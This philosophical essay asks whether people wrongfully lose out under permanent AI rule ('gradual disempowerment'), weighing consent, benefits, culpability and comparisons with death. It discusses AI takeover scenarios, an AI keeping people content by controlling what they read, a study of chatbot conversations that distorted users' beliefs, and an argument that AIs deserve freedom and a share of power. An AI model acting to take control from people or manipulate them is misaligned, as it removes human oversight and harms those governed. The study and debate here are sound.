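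Finneron-Burns thinks humanity can end while humans survive, because she takes humanity to consist of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Her examples include a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world where everyone's life is wretched, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Harsh disempowerment might therefore count as the end of humanity, but comfortable disempowerment would not unless people need to govern themselves to flourish.

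### Whose loss is a child's loss?

Scheffler deliberately doesn't centre his argument on children, since people without children also care about who comes after them. But many parents would probably mind what disempowerment did to their children more than anything it did to them personally, and it is not obvious whether this complaint belongs to the parents or the children.

A girl who is ten when her country comes under AI rule will never vote in an election that decides anything. She already exists, so the non-identity problem does not apply to her. She has more to complain about than her grandmother does, because she has perhaps seventy years ahead of her. Her parents may have to make the complaint for her, but the loss is still hers.

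Her parents also lose something of their own. Parents spend about twenty years bringing up a child, and many hope she will become an adult who runs her own life and helps to run her society. Comfortable disempowerment would defeat the second hope. They also want to be able to protect her, but if the AI changed its treatment of children, they could do nothing about it. They could object to this helplessness even if she never came to any harm. Some people might decide not to have children in such a world, and would give up one of the most important parts of a human life.

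We can gauge the parents' own complaint by imagining that the girl loses nothing. Suppose she becomes a contented gardener who would never have voted anyway, though her father had hoped she would be a minister. He is disappointed, but he would have been just as disappointed if she had chosen gardening in a democracy, and he would have had no complaint against anyone then. He can still complain that he is unable to protect her. If she does mind losing her say, his sorrow for her is his own, but it would normally be smaller than her loss.

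Harsh disempowerment would be another matter. Watching a daughter grow up in confinement could be as bad for many parents as being confined themselves.

### Objections to counting this complaint

Including living people's complaints about their descendants' future may count the same harm more than once. If a girl's loss counts, and her parents and four grandparents each complain about it too, her loss seems to count seven times as much as that of a child with no living relatives. This can't happen on a strict contractualist view, but it can under limited aggregation if the relatives' complaints are serious enough. The sensible remedy is to count only what each relative personally loses, such as a life project or the power to protect her, which weakens their complaints but doesn't remove them.

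It is also doubtful whether anyone's preferences about other people's lives should count. A landowner in 1800 may have wanted his descendants to keep his estate, his religion and his servants, but few people think they wronged him by choosing otherwise. Scheffler partly concedes the point when he says that in valuing things "we lay claim to the future". The bus driver can reply that, unlike the landowner, she wants her descendants to be free to disagree with her.

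That is a good reply unless her descendants turn out to prefer AI rule. If almost everyone in 2150 is glad of it, her wish that they should govern themselves looks more like the landowner's and should not count for much. The trade unionist is in a slightly better position, because she can complain about what has happened to her own work. Even she could not insist that anyone carry it on, and if the next generation had simply lost interest in unions, she would have had no grievance, however unlucky she was. Her complaint is against the people who made it impossible for anyone to continue that work.

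A more basic objection is that most of this will happen after the bus driver is dead, when nothing can hurt her. (The same puzzle arises about how death can harm the person who dies.) Scheffler replies that people care about what happens after they die, and that this is not obviously a mistake. But people can care about something without being harmed by it. It seems better to say that the harm occurs while she is alive. If the unionist's cause is already doomed, her work is futile when she does it, even though this is only proved later.

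Kaczmarek and Beard go further in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, arguing that the dead can be wronged too. They claim that human extinction would wrong forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less morally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, permanent disempowerment might wrong people who died fighting for the vote. But their sacrifice gave several generations a vote, and later disempowerment would not undo that.

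In any case, the objection applies to only part of the complaint that people now alive have. If disempowerment begins in their lifetime, they will see and care that their political hopes have failed.

### How it compares with losing one's own freedom

Scheffler describes a choice that might help measure how much people care about the future: die sooner and let humanity survive, or live longer as the only human left. He says he would not hesitate to die sooner. But life as the last person on earth would be dreadful in itself, so his answer doesn't show how much he would give up purely for the sake of future people.

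A fairer test would be to offer the bus driver an extra year of life on the condition that a benevolent AI permanently governs her grandchildren's society, which would otherwise go on governing itself. She might well refuse, but it is harder to believe that many people would refuse thirty extra years. Willingness to make a sacrifice is also an uncertain guide to the strength of a complaint. A man may be willing to die for his family's honour, but when somebody insults it, his complaint is less serious than a complaint against being killed.

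For most people, the complaint about their descendants' future is probably weaker than the complaint about their own freedom. The AI has power over the bus driver's own choices every day for the rest of her life. Her hopes for what comes after her mostly survive, because her grandchildren are alive and well. Permanence may also add less to her complaint than one would expect. Scheffler notes that almost nobody is troubled to learn that the universe will end in billions of years, and thinks we need only a long and healthy future for humanity, not an endless one. Ten thousand years of AI rule would presumably trouble her about as much as an eternity of it.

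For some people, the complaint about the future may be the stronger one. The unionist and the constitution's author may have devoted more of themselves to what would come later than to anything they still plan to do, and under contractualism this can count as a reason that people in their position typically have. Age also matters. A woman of ninety has only a few years of her own freedom left to lose, so if she has a serious complaint about AI rule, most of it may concern what happens after her death.

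## Do benefits, consent or a gradual change remove the complaint?

A defender of the transition to AI rule could agree that freedom, standing and self-government matter, and still deny that the retired bus driver has much to complain about. He might say that she had hardly any power to begin with and gained more than she lost. He might add that she used AI willingly at every step, and that nobody in particular took anything from her.

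### Having little power to lose

How much she has lost depends on the baseline. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions now serve people tolerably well, but add that this doesn't make those institutions just. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* asks how well institutions would have to serve people for the baseline to count as healthy.

Compared with life today, many people would lose very little influence under AI rule. Bales notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control. Someone living under that dictator has no influence for an AI to take, and in comfortable disempowerment she would at least be safe.

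But people's present circumstances may not last. A Portuguese woman who was twenty in 1970 had spent her whole life under a dictatorship, and five years later she could vote in free elections. If we compare AI rule with how people's lives would have gone without advanced AI, someone living under a dictator today loses the chance of a similar change. It is hard to say how likely that change was. The comparison can also weaken the complaints of people in democracies, since some democracies would have decayed even without AI.

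The remaining option is to compare AI rule with what people are entitled to. Suppose a man is in prison for a crime he did not commit, and an official destroys the only evidence that could free him. The official can't defend himself by saying that the man had no freedom to lose. Similarly, people who have never had a say might object to an AI that makes sure they never will.

A contractualist can't reject a principle that permits AI rule on the ground that people are entitled to govern themselves. That would be circular, because the theory is supposed to work out what people are entitled to. Scanlon instead compares how someone would fare under one principle with how she would fare under another. This is closest to the comparison with life without advanced AI, except that the realistic alternative may be a world with advanced AI that people can still switch off.

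On that comparison, people with little power today have a weaker complaint if their prospects were poor anyway. They would have no complaint only if they would never have gained any influence, and hardly anyone can be sure of that.

### What the aristocrats lost

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses the European aristocracy as a warning. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were ideally placed to own the new factories and railways. Within a century or two they were minor figures, because most of the new wealth went to newcomers in new industries. People who expect to live off their shares in an AI economy could fall behind in the same way.

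The AI researcher Matthew Barnett drew a more optimistic conclusion in a comment on that essay. He argued that aristocrats were individuals who did not all have an interest in keeping peasants out of power. Many profited from industry while their class declined, and they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. He thinks people could likewise do well while AI systems gained most of the power. Fortune reported that Barnett later joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. He therefore has a stake in the argument.

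Barnett asks what happened to individual aristocrats, so a contractualist has to take him seriously, but the history is mixed. Others in the same discussion disagreed about whether the nobility's heirs are still rich. One observed that we notice the royal families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, so the few rich dukes people can name today are a poor sample.

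Where the aristocrats ended up matters more. A British duke who lost control of local elections still had his seat in the House of Lords. When most hereditary peers lost those seats in 1999, they became free to vote and stand in elections to the House of Commons. They ended up with about as much political influence as everyone else, whereas people in comfortable disempowerment would have none at all. Barnett mostly has a milder outcome in mind, in which humans keep their property and legal rights and share power with AIs. If people could still change the terms on which they lived, they would not be permanently disempowered, and his argument would not apply to the bus driver.

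The aristocrats also lost a power over others that they should never have had, and Barnett thinks the same may be true of humans. He argues that sophisticated AIs with preferences of their own, whatever they are made of, deserve freedom and a share in shaping the future, as human children do when they grow up. He suggests that designing AIs purely to serve us is like engineering a child only to serve its parents.

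If the AIs are persons, people can't demand to stay in charge of them, just as parents can't demand to stay in charge of their grown children. But grown children don't take away their parents' votes. Barnett's case for AI autonomy therefore answers the complaint about losing dominance but not the complaint about having no say.

### Gains to her and gains to others

Suppose that AI rule gives the bus driver new knees and doubles her pension. These gains can make up for her losses because both occur in her own life, so anyone who compares her position under two principles should count the gains as well as the losses. If the money goes to shareholders instead, or if billions of AI persons flourish, she isn't compensated for what she lost. The shareholders and the AIs would have their own claims to compare with hers.

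People who lose control to an AI may still have a complaint even if they also benefit. If a company demolished a man's house while he was on holiday and built him a better one, he might like the new house and still have a complaint, because the decision was his to make. A benefit also justifies a loss only if the person could not have had one without the other. Suppose an AI that people cannot switch off replaces a woman's knees. If an AI that people could switch off would have replaced them just as well, the new knees do not justify her loss of control.

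### Patients whom advanced AI would save

Some people might not live long enough to benefit from a slower and safer approach. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which superintelligence might be able to cure.

Bostrom considers only people now alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it they have 1,400, which is roughly what people could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

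(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and *x* would have to be below a third.

This *x* covers only extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100%, since it is far from certain that everyone would die. By this measure, disempowerment matters only if it makes people's years worse. Bostrom's model can account for this because it weights the quality of years before and after the launch separately. Let *q* be the value of a year under AI rule as a fraction of a year now. If everyone survived and lived for 1,400 years, AI rule would be better as long as *q* was above 40/1,400, or about 3%. If AI rule added only 20 years, *q* would have to be above 40/60, or two-thirds.

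These figures give each extra year the same value, but Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His later models allow for this and still favour fairly short delays in many cases. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom looks almost entirely at well-being and leaves out most of what people actually prefer. This omission is serious here because *q* could be close to or above 1 if the bus driver is happy from day to day, without counting her objection to living under a power that nobody can check.

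We also can't tell from an average who gains. Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would therefore pass his test, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42. Each person could regard this as a gamble with her own life if nobody knew who would survive, but if everyone knew, the launch would be killing 97 people for the sake of three.

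Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. One such person might be a man of eighty-two who will die of heart failure within a year unless an AI finds a treatment. His age is no reason to think he cares less about living. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

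This patient would probably gain more from AI rule than he lost, so he would have little to complain about overall. That isn't true of the healthy bus driver, but if death is worse than disempowerment, a view that compares single claims seems to side with the patient. This is awkward for anyone who expects contractualism to protect people from AI rule. Unless many weaker complaints can together outweigh the patient's, one dying man might be enough to justify disempowering everybody.

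The patient has a claim to treatment, and whether people can vote the AI out afterwards makes no difference to his heart. If an AI under human control could find the treatment in time, his claim does not support AI rule. The case is harder if keeping AI under human control delays the treatment. About 62 million people die each year at the present rate, and an earlier launch might prevent some of those deaths. In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, but the patient could die during even a short pause.

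Still, he may not be entitled to everything that would save him. Most people think it would be wrong for a man with failing kidneys to take one of his neighbour's, even if he will die without it and the neighbour could live well with one. Similarly, a person whom the transition would save can demand a great deal of help from others, but perhaps not that they live permanently under a power they never accepted. A defender of the transition could reply that the AI's rule is a side effect of the cure, not the means to it, which would weaken the analogy. Either way, the bus driver still has a complaint, though his claim may outweigh it.

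### Agreeing one step at a time

Zvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily giving AI systems more and more power in a vicious cycle. If they do this voluntarily, they may seem to have no right to object.

But someone can agree to each step without agreeing to the result. Suppose the bus driver let an AI book her appointments, then manage her savings, and then tell her which candidate suited her best. Nobody asked her whether she wanted AI systems to govern her permanently, and none of these choices would have caused that by itself. Some people had less choice than she did, such as the owner of a small firm whose competitors had already automated. And she could agree only for herself. If most patients come to prefer an AI, a nurse may lose his job without ever having used one.

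Consent can make power legitimate. In Bales's example, a basketball coach does not disempower the players, because they have agreed to the training. But the players can also leave the team if they change their minds, an option that people under permanent disempowerment don't have.

A deliberate decision by everyone would be more convincing. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, but Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

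He admits it is hard to say what asking them would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that no project affecting many people would go ahead if each of them could veto it, but that anything less than a veto leaves individuals with no right to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree.

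If 80% of people agreed to permanent AI rule, about 1.6 billion would still have refused or been too young to say, and they could not reverse the decision in a later vote. The losers of an ordinary election also have to live with the result, but they can try to reverse it next time, which is a large part of why it is reasonable to expect them to accept it.

The vote would cancel, or nearly cancel, the complaint of people who knew what they were doing and voted in favour. (John Stuart Mill would have had doubts even about them, since he thought the value of freedom could not justify selling oneself into slavery.) Those who voted against would still have a complaint, though a weaker one because they took part in the decision. Step-by-step consent weakens complaints much less, since most people were never asked.

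### Coming to like it

If nearly everyone is content after twenty years of AI rule, a defender could argue that this contentment is as good as consent. Barnett expects his own view to become more popular over time. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replied that if we change ourselves to value whoever controls the future, their takeover will be desirable by definition, but asked why we shouldn't then modify our values to be happy with anything at all.

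Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has it because it fits her limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox may suffer less once he stops wanting the grapes, but his opinion isn't evidence that they are sour.

Some evidence suggests that people rate AI more highly when they may be relying on it too much. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received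 higher approval than average.

Sharma and colleagues also found about fifty cases where people sent messages the AI had drafted, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". In about fifty other cases, people came to believe elaborate falsehoods with the AI's encouragement, and most expressed no regret. So people can approve of something that is misleading them, and some never find out. The study covers single conversations that people were free to end, so it provides little evidence about contentment over decades. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer.

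Adaptation alone is no reason to doubt that people are content. A woman who moves to a small town for her husband's job may come to love it, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really. A reasonable test is whether she would still choose the town if she could leave and knew how she had come to like it. People under AI rule would pass a similar test if they would turn down the vote when they could have it and knew how they had come to be content without it. They would then have lost less than they feared, and their complaint would be weaker. But their contentment would not excuse the builders for making the decision without them.

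This defence fails completely if the AI made people content by controlling what they read and heard, because the builders would then be relying on a second wrong to excuse the first.

### Who owes an answer

A complaint needs someone to answer it, and gradual disempowerment might seem to leave nobody who can. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* points out that a system can settle into a bad state that nobody in it wanted.

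It may not be possible to hold the AI systems accountable. An engineering manager quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) says that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The study also describes how companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift responsibility onto users or the AI itself, though these measures do not remove the companies' responsibility.

Some of the people responsible would be easy to identify. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the dominant countries. It argues that disempowerment therefore need not reach everyone, because such a small group would have little reason to compete so hard that its own members lost power. But if those people could cooperate to protect their own influence, they could presumably have cooperated to protect other people's, and a disempowered person, such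 as a bus driver, can complain that they didn't.

Those responsible might reply that the outcome was inevitable. Mechanize's founders have argued that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix the course of technology, whatever anyone chooses. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that this ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. Even if Mechanize's founders are right, "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, just as it would be for a burglar who could prove that another burglar was about to rob the same house.

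A better excuse is that nobody knew how to prevent gradual disempowerment, since people can't owe others what is impossible. According to *Position*, the conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. But a minister who doesn't know how to stop the whole process may still be able to refuse one handover that could never be reversed.

Most people who contributed would have done very little. A baker, for example, might have let an AI do her accounts and order her flour. If she had refused, nothing would have changed, so the bus driver has almost no complaint against her in particular. The same is true of hundreds of millions of others, so the complaint seems to disappear when we consider them one by one.

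Contractualism can deal with this better than one might expect, because it tests principles as well as single acts. Suppose a principle lets anyone hand any decision to AI whenever doing so is beneficial, even if people can never take it back. If everyone acts on it, the bus driver ends up permanently disempowered, and she can object to the principle on the basis of that entire loss. Since all the small contributions add up to a loss in her own life, her objection doesn't combine the losses of different people.

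A stricter principle would let people hand important decisions to AI only if they could take them back. The baker would hardly notice the difference, but the patient with heart failure might object strongly if the rule delayed his treatment. Even though nobody intended what happened to the bus driver, she can reject the permissive principle unless the patient or someone else has at least as strong an objection to the stricter one.

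This doesn't mean the baker should have given up AI by herself. She could reasonably reject a principle that required this, because it would have put her out of business for nothing. Her duty was to follow a common rule if there was one, and perhaps to support having one. Legislators and the heads of AI companies had the power to make such a rule, so they bear most of the responsibility for answering the complaint.

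The lack of a particular culprit would cancel the complaint only if nobody could have foreseen the outcome or done anything to make it less likely. People who handed over decisions in 2015 could perhaps have made that defence. Those who run AI companies now have less excuse, because they have had time to read the warning that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025.

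## Can a life without control be as great a loss as death?

The retired bus driver may have a valid complaint even though she receives benefits, consented to small steps and can't point to an obvious culprit. But her complaint may still be far weaker than one against being killed. If she had to choose between comfortable disempowerment and a painless death tonight, she would almost certainly choose to live. So death would be worse for her, but we can't infer from her choice how much worse.

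### What a person loses by dying

Being dead doesn't hurt, so philosophers need to explain why death is bad for the person who dies. McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, describes a broad consensus in favour of the deprivation account, on which death is a misfortune to the extent that it deprives someone of a future life that would have been good. He quotes John Broome, who measures the loss as the goodness of the longer life the person would have had minus the goodness of the shorter one she got. This also helps explain how anything can harm someone who no longer exists, because the comparison is between two lives and doesn't require anyone to be around afterwards to feel the difference.

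We can measure the loss from disempowerment in the same way, by subtracting the value of her life under the AI from the value of the life she would have had if people had kept control. Because she goes on living, disempowerment is a smaller loss to her than death unless her remaining life is not worth living.

Suppose a year scores 1 if it is about as good as a year can be and 0 if it is no better than being dead. Let a year in a society that governs itself score 0.8, a year of comfortable disempowerment 0.6 and a year of harsh disempowerment 0.1. These scores are invented, but they show how the comparison works for a woman of 20 with 60 years left and a man of 75 with 10.

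| | Loss from death | Loss from harsh disempowerment | Loss from comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 20, 60 years ahead | 60 × 0.8 = 48 | 60 × 0.7 = 42 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 |
| Man of 75, 10 years ahead | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |

For both of them, comfortable disempowerment is a quarter as great a loss as death, and harsh disempowerment is seven-eighths as great. The number of years cancels out. If *g* is the score of a year in freedom and *r* the score of a year under the AI, the loss from disempowerment is (*g* − *r*)/*g* of the loss from death. The two losses are equal only when *r* is 0, and disempowerment is the greater loss only when *r* is negative, as it might be for someone in constant agony.

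The number of years matters a great deal when comparing losses between people. The young woman loses 12 through comfortable disempowerment, while the old man loses 8 by dying. So on the deprivation account alone, losing control can be a greater loss to one person than death is to another.

If losing political control lowers the value of each year by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, the young woman should be indifferent between living to 80 under the AI and living to 65 in a free society. Sixty years at 0.6 and forty-five years at 0.8 both come to 36. She should also accept any risk of immediate death below 25% if she would otherwise get all sixty years in the free society. Many people would refuse both trades. Most of the elderly hospital patients Bostrom cites would not give up more than a month, or about 8%, of a remaining year even for excellent health. They were near the end of their lives,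 when people may guard their time more closely, but their answers suggest that a quarter is a generous allowance for losing political control in good health.

The allowance might be fairer if life under the AI were also duller. A blog post, *The AI takeover* (2025), predicts that people would lose their pride in driving civilisation forward, and that their emotional lives might become shallower. People could only pretend to be brave in a perfectly safe world, and generosity would hardly be a virtue where everyone had plenty. The post puts this emotional loss anywhere from slight to very substantial. But if the AI gave the young woman eighty more years instead of sixty, each at 0.6, her total would be 48 and she would have lost nothing on this measure.

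### Caring about one's later self

The simple version of the deprivation account implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, because one then has the most life to lose. On this view, if we begin to exist at conception, the greatest misfortune anyone can suffer is to die as a newly formed embryo. McMahan finds this highly implausible. About two-thirds of human embryos die naturally before birth, and no scientifically advanced society spends more than a tiny part of its medical research budget on preventing these deaths.

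His alternative starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A man is dying, and a surgeon transplants one half of his brain into each of his two identical triplet brothers, whose own hemispheres have been destroyed. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other, so strictly speaking he has ceased to exist. Yet before the operation he had as much reason to care about each one's future as if it were going to be his own. Parfit concluded that what gives us reason to care about our own futures is the continuity of our minds, which comes in degrees.

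In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan makes the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depend on how large the benefit will be and how strongly she is connected now to the future self who will receive it. On this account, a fetus has a long life ahead but almost no connection to it, so death is a much smaller misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult.

Suppose the woman of 20 is fully connected to herself over the next thirty years and half as strongly over the thirty after that. She then loses 24 + 12 = 36 by dying and 6 + 3 = 9 by comfortable disempowerment. Disempowerment is still a quarter as great a loss as death, because the same discount applies to both. But the man of 75 still loses 8 by dying, because his remaining years are all in the near future and aren't discounted. Her loss from disempowerment was 50% larger than his loss from death before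 the discount, and is now only slightly larger.

The discount has a much larger effect if AI rule itself weakens the connection. The AI might change the young woman's memories and values so thoroughly that she has only a fifth of the normal connection to the person she becomes. That person's sixty pleasant years at 0.6 would then be worth only 60 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 7.2 to the woman now. Ignoring the discount for distance, she would lose about 41 of the 48 she would lose by dying. Comfortable disempowerment leaves people's minds alone by definition, but this calculation helps explain why Greenblatt would count rewiring everyone's brain as a form of death.

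Babies are a harder case. A girl born a week before the takeover has hardly any connection to the adult she will become, so by McMahan's reasoning she has little present interest in either living or keeping control. Disempowerment might still frustrate the interests she has later, whereas death would prevent her from having any. McMahan used to appeal to later interests to explain why it is wrong to injure a fetus, but he now thinks this explanation often fails. He describes a woman born with spina bifida because her mother refused to take folic acid. The condition affects whom she meets, what work she does and whom she marries, so most of what she cares about as an adult would not have existed in the healthier life, and she may have no reason of her own to regret the life she has.

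A girl raised under AI rule could grow up to see the life she would have had without it as alien. McMahan distinguishes interests in particular people and projects, which depend on how a life has gone, from generic interests such as avoiding suffering. Harsh disempowerment frustrates generic interests, so she would have a serious complaint about it at any age. Whether comfortable disempowerment also frustrates them depends on whether being free of a master is a generic interest or one that people develop only in certain societies. This problem affects adults' complaints much less, because adults already have strong interests when the AI takes over, and it frustrates those interests immediately.

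### Dying and being killed

The figures so far measure how bad it is to die, but a complaint against being killed is about more than lost years. Otherwise, murdering the man of 75 would be a sixth as wrong as murdering the woman of 20. McMahan rejects this. Breaking someone's arms is worse than breaking his little finger, and stealing $5,000 is worse than stealing $5, but killing a thirty-year-old does not seem worse than killing a forty-year-old. He thinks a killer fails to respect the worth of the person killed, and all persons have equal worth however much good life they have left. In law, it is murder to take the organs of a permanently unconscious man who would have died the next day.

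The old man's complaint therefore depends on how he would die. If he has heart failure that an AI could have cured, the relevant figure may be 8, which is less than the young woman's 12. If someone proposes to kill him to keep her free, he has the same complaint against being killed as anyone else, and the 8 hardly matters.

The figures also leave out her complaints about unchecked power and lost standing, which concern her status, not her welfare. Those who set up a permanent ruler over her also disrespect her by treating her agreement as unnecessary. The question is whether this is as disrespectful as killing her. McMahan mentions self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy as capacities that many people think give a person her worth. Killing her destroys all of them, while comfortable disempowerment leaves them intact but makes her judgment about shared affairs irrelevant.

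We also usually think that the seriousness of disrespect short of killing depends on the act. Reading a prisoner's letters and locking him in solitary confinement may both express contempt, but the confinement gives him a far stronger complaint. By that standard, comfortable disempowerment is a serious affront but well short of the worst. Complaints about status narrow the gap between disempowerment and death, though nobody knows how to calculate by how much. They would narrow it most in the harsh case, where the welfare loss is already close to that of death.

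### Projects, authorship and finality

Adding up years may be the wrong way to measure a life. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, argues from the nature of well-being that no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. Schönherr (2018), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, explains that Dorsey separates the two by their effect on people's global projects, the plans and relationships that characterise all or much of a person's life, such as becoming a philosopher. The person must genuinely endorse these projects with full awareness. On this view, anything that wrecks such a project is worse than any amount of harm that wrecks none, and death is so bad because it wrecks them.

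Disempowerment can also wreck a person's main projects. Dorsey's view would put the trade unionist, whose cause was winning workers a say, in the same category as someone who is dying. The bus driver mostly would not belong there, because her main projects are her family and friends. Dorsey's view also makes sense of the thought that dying at 85, with one's work finished, can be a smaller loss than seeing that work destroyed at 40, although projects centred on loved ones are rarely finished.

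The two losses are on the same side of Dorsey's line, but they may still be unequal. Schönherr imagines Bob, whose life project is playing the trombone. When the noise starts giving him terrible headaches, he switches to the flute, his second choice, and seems to lose little. Thwarted projects, Schönherr argues, form a continuous series from a person's most important one down to unimportant ones, and he doubts that any single step in the series is decisive. (He objects mainly to what Dorsey's line implies about adding harms across people.) The unionist's loss is far worse than Bob's, but she may still raise her children and learn to paint. Death would end those projects as well. In harsh disempowerment, someone in permanent confinement might have no project left to pursue, and then Dorsey's view gives little reason to think she has lost much less than her life.

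Autonomy could also matter more than the figures suggest. If it is one part of well-being among several, as Wall thinks, losing some of it lowers each year's value a little. But it might multiply the value of everything else. Let a year be worth *w* × *a*, where *w* is the value of its other goods and *a*, between 0 and 1, is how much control the person has over her own life. If *w* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.75, the year is worth 0.6, the figure for comfortable disempowerment. If *a* fell to 0, even the most pleasant year would be worth nothing, and she would lose as much as if she had died.

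Raz comes fairly close to this when he says that people in a society built around individual choice can prosper only by being autonomous. He limits the claim to such societies, so it might apply to the bus driver but not to a woman born under the AI three generations later. The extreme version is hard to believe in any society. Many toddlers have very good lives with almost none of the abilities that Raz's conditions require. The bus driver also still decides where to live and whom to love, so her *a* would be far above 0.

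Frances Kamm argued in *Morality, Mortality* (1993) that death is bad for reasons beyond the goods it deprives us of. She describes a man who can have a fixed amount of good life now, or fall into a coma and have the same amount later. He might understandably choose the coma, even though he gains no extra life, because it postpones the moment when everything is over for him. Kamm also thinks that death is an insult to people because it takes away what they already have and shows how vulnerable they were. This helps explain why we mind not existing after our deaths more than not having existed before our births, when we had nothing to take.

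Disempowerment involves a similar insult. Citizens whose votes had counted would discover that they kept this power only until something stronger came along. Their great-grandchildren, who never had it, would not suffer this insult. But the finality is mostly specific to death. The bus driver's life as a citizen is over for good, yet she can still look forward to Sunday. So on Kamm's account, the figures understate how bad both losses are, and probably understate death by more.

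### States that people rate as worse than death

The score of 0.6 was invented, so it would help to know how people value real lives with little control. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital, all aged 60 or over, to compare ten conditions with death on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, more than half of the patients rated each of these as no better than death: incontinence, depending on a breathing machine or a feeding tube, being unable to get out of bed, constant confusion, and needing care all the time. Fewer than 5% rated being in a wheelchair as worse than death, and more than three-quarters rated staying at home all day, or living with constant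 moderate pain, as better than death.

This may be weaker evidence than it first seems that losing control can be as bad as dying. Rubin gives reasons for caution in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel. Each question named a single problem, which can make that problem seem more important than it would as part of a whole life, and patients may have understood very different things by "incontinence". The Pennsylvania Gazette adds that none of the patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. Many who said they would rather be dead than on a breathing machine had apparently not told their doctors to keep them off one.

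The answers also change with the setting. *Does context matter?*, an experiment in three countries, found that people in the United Kingdom valued 12.2% of the health states as worse than being dead when they had no further information, and 24.6% when they imagined having three months to live and limited support. The share rose from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia. If the same person can rate a condition as better or worse than death depending on the support available, people are likely to rate a well-supplied life under an AI highly.

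Losing control is also only part of what people dread. The PAIR Center's *Catherine Auriemma Discusses Patient Perspectives on States-Worse-Than-Death for SAGE Podcast* (2022) summarises a study in which 29 older adults with serious illnesses discussed what would make life no better than death. They most often mentioned being a burden on loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, just over half of respondents could think of a condition so bad that they would prefer immediate death, and most of them described a vegetative state or severe brain damage. The bus driver can think clearly and has her grandchildren, so none of these conditions describes her.

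On average, people still give very restricted lives positive scores. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* asked people about the worst state on a questionnaire for those with impaired mobility, with extreme problems in all seven areas it covers. Two-thirds of the general public preferred it to being dead, as did 72% of people with impaired mobility. The two groups' average values were 0.17 and 0.24, respectively, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. A score of 0.1 for harsh disempowerment is lower than either, so anyone who uses it is already assuming a very bleak life.

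Oregon allows terminally ill adults to take a lethal drug prescribed by a doctor. In 2025, 400 people died this way. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) records that 356 of them (89%) were concerned about losing autonomy, while only 37% were concerned about inadequate pain control. On its own, the 89% figure might suggest that people care more about running their own lives than about staying alive.

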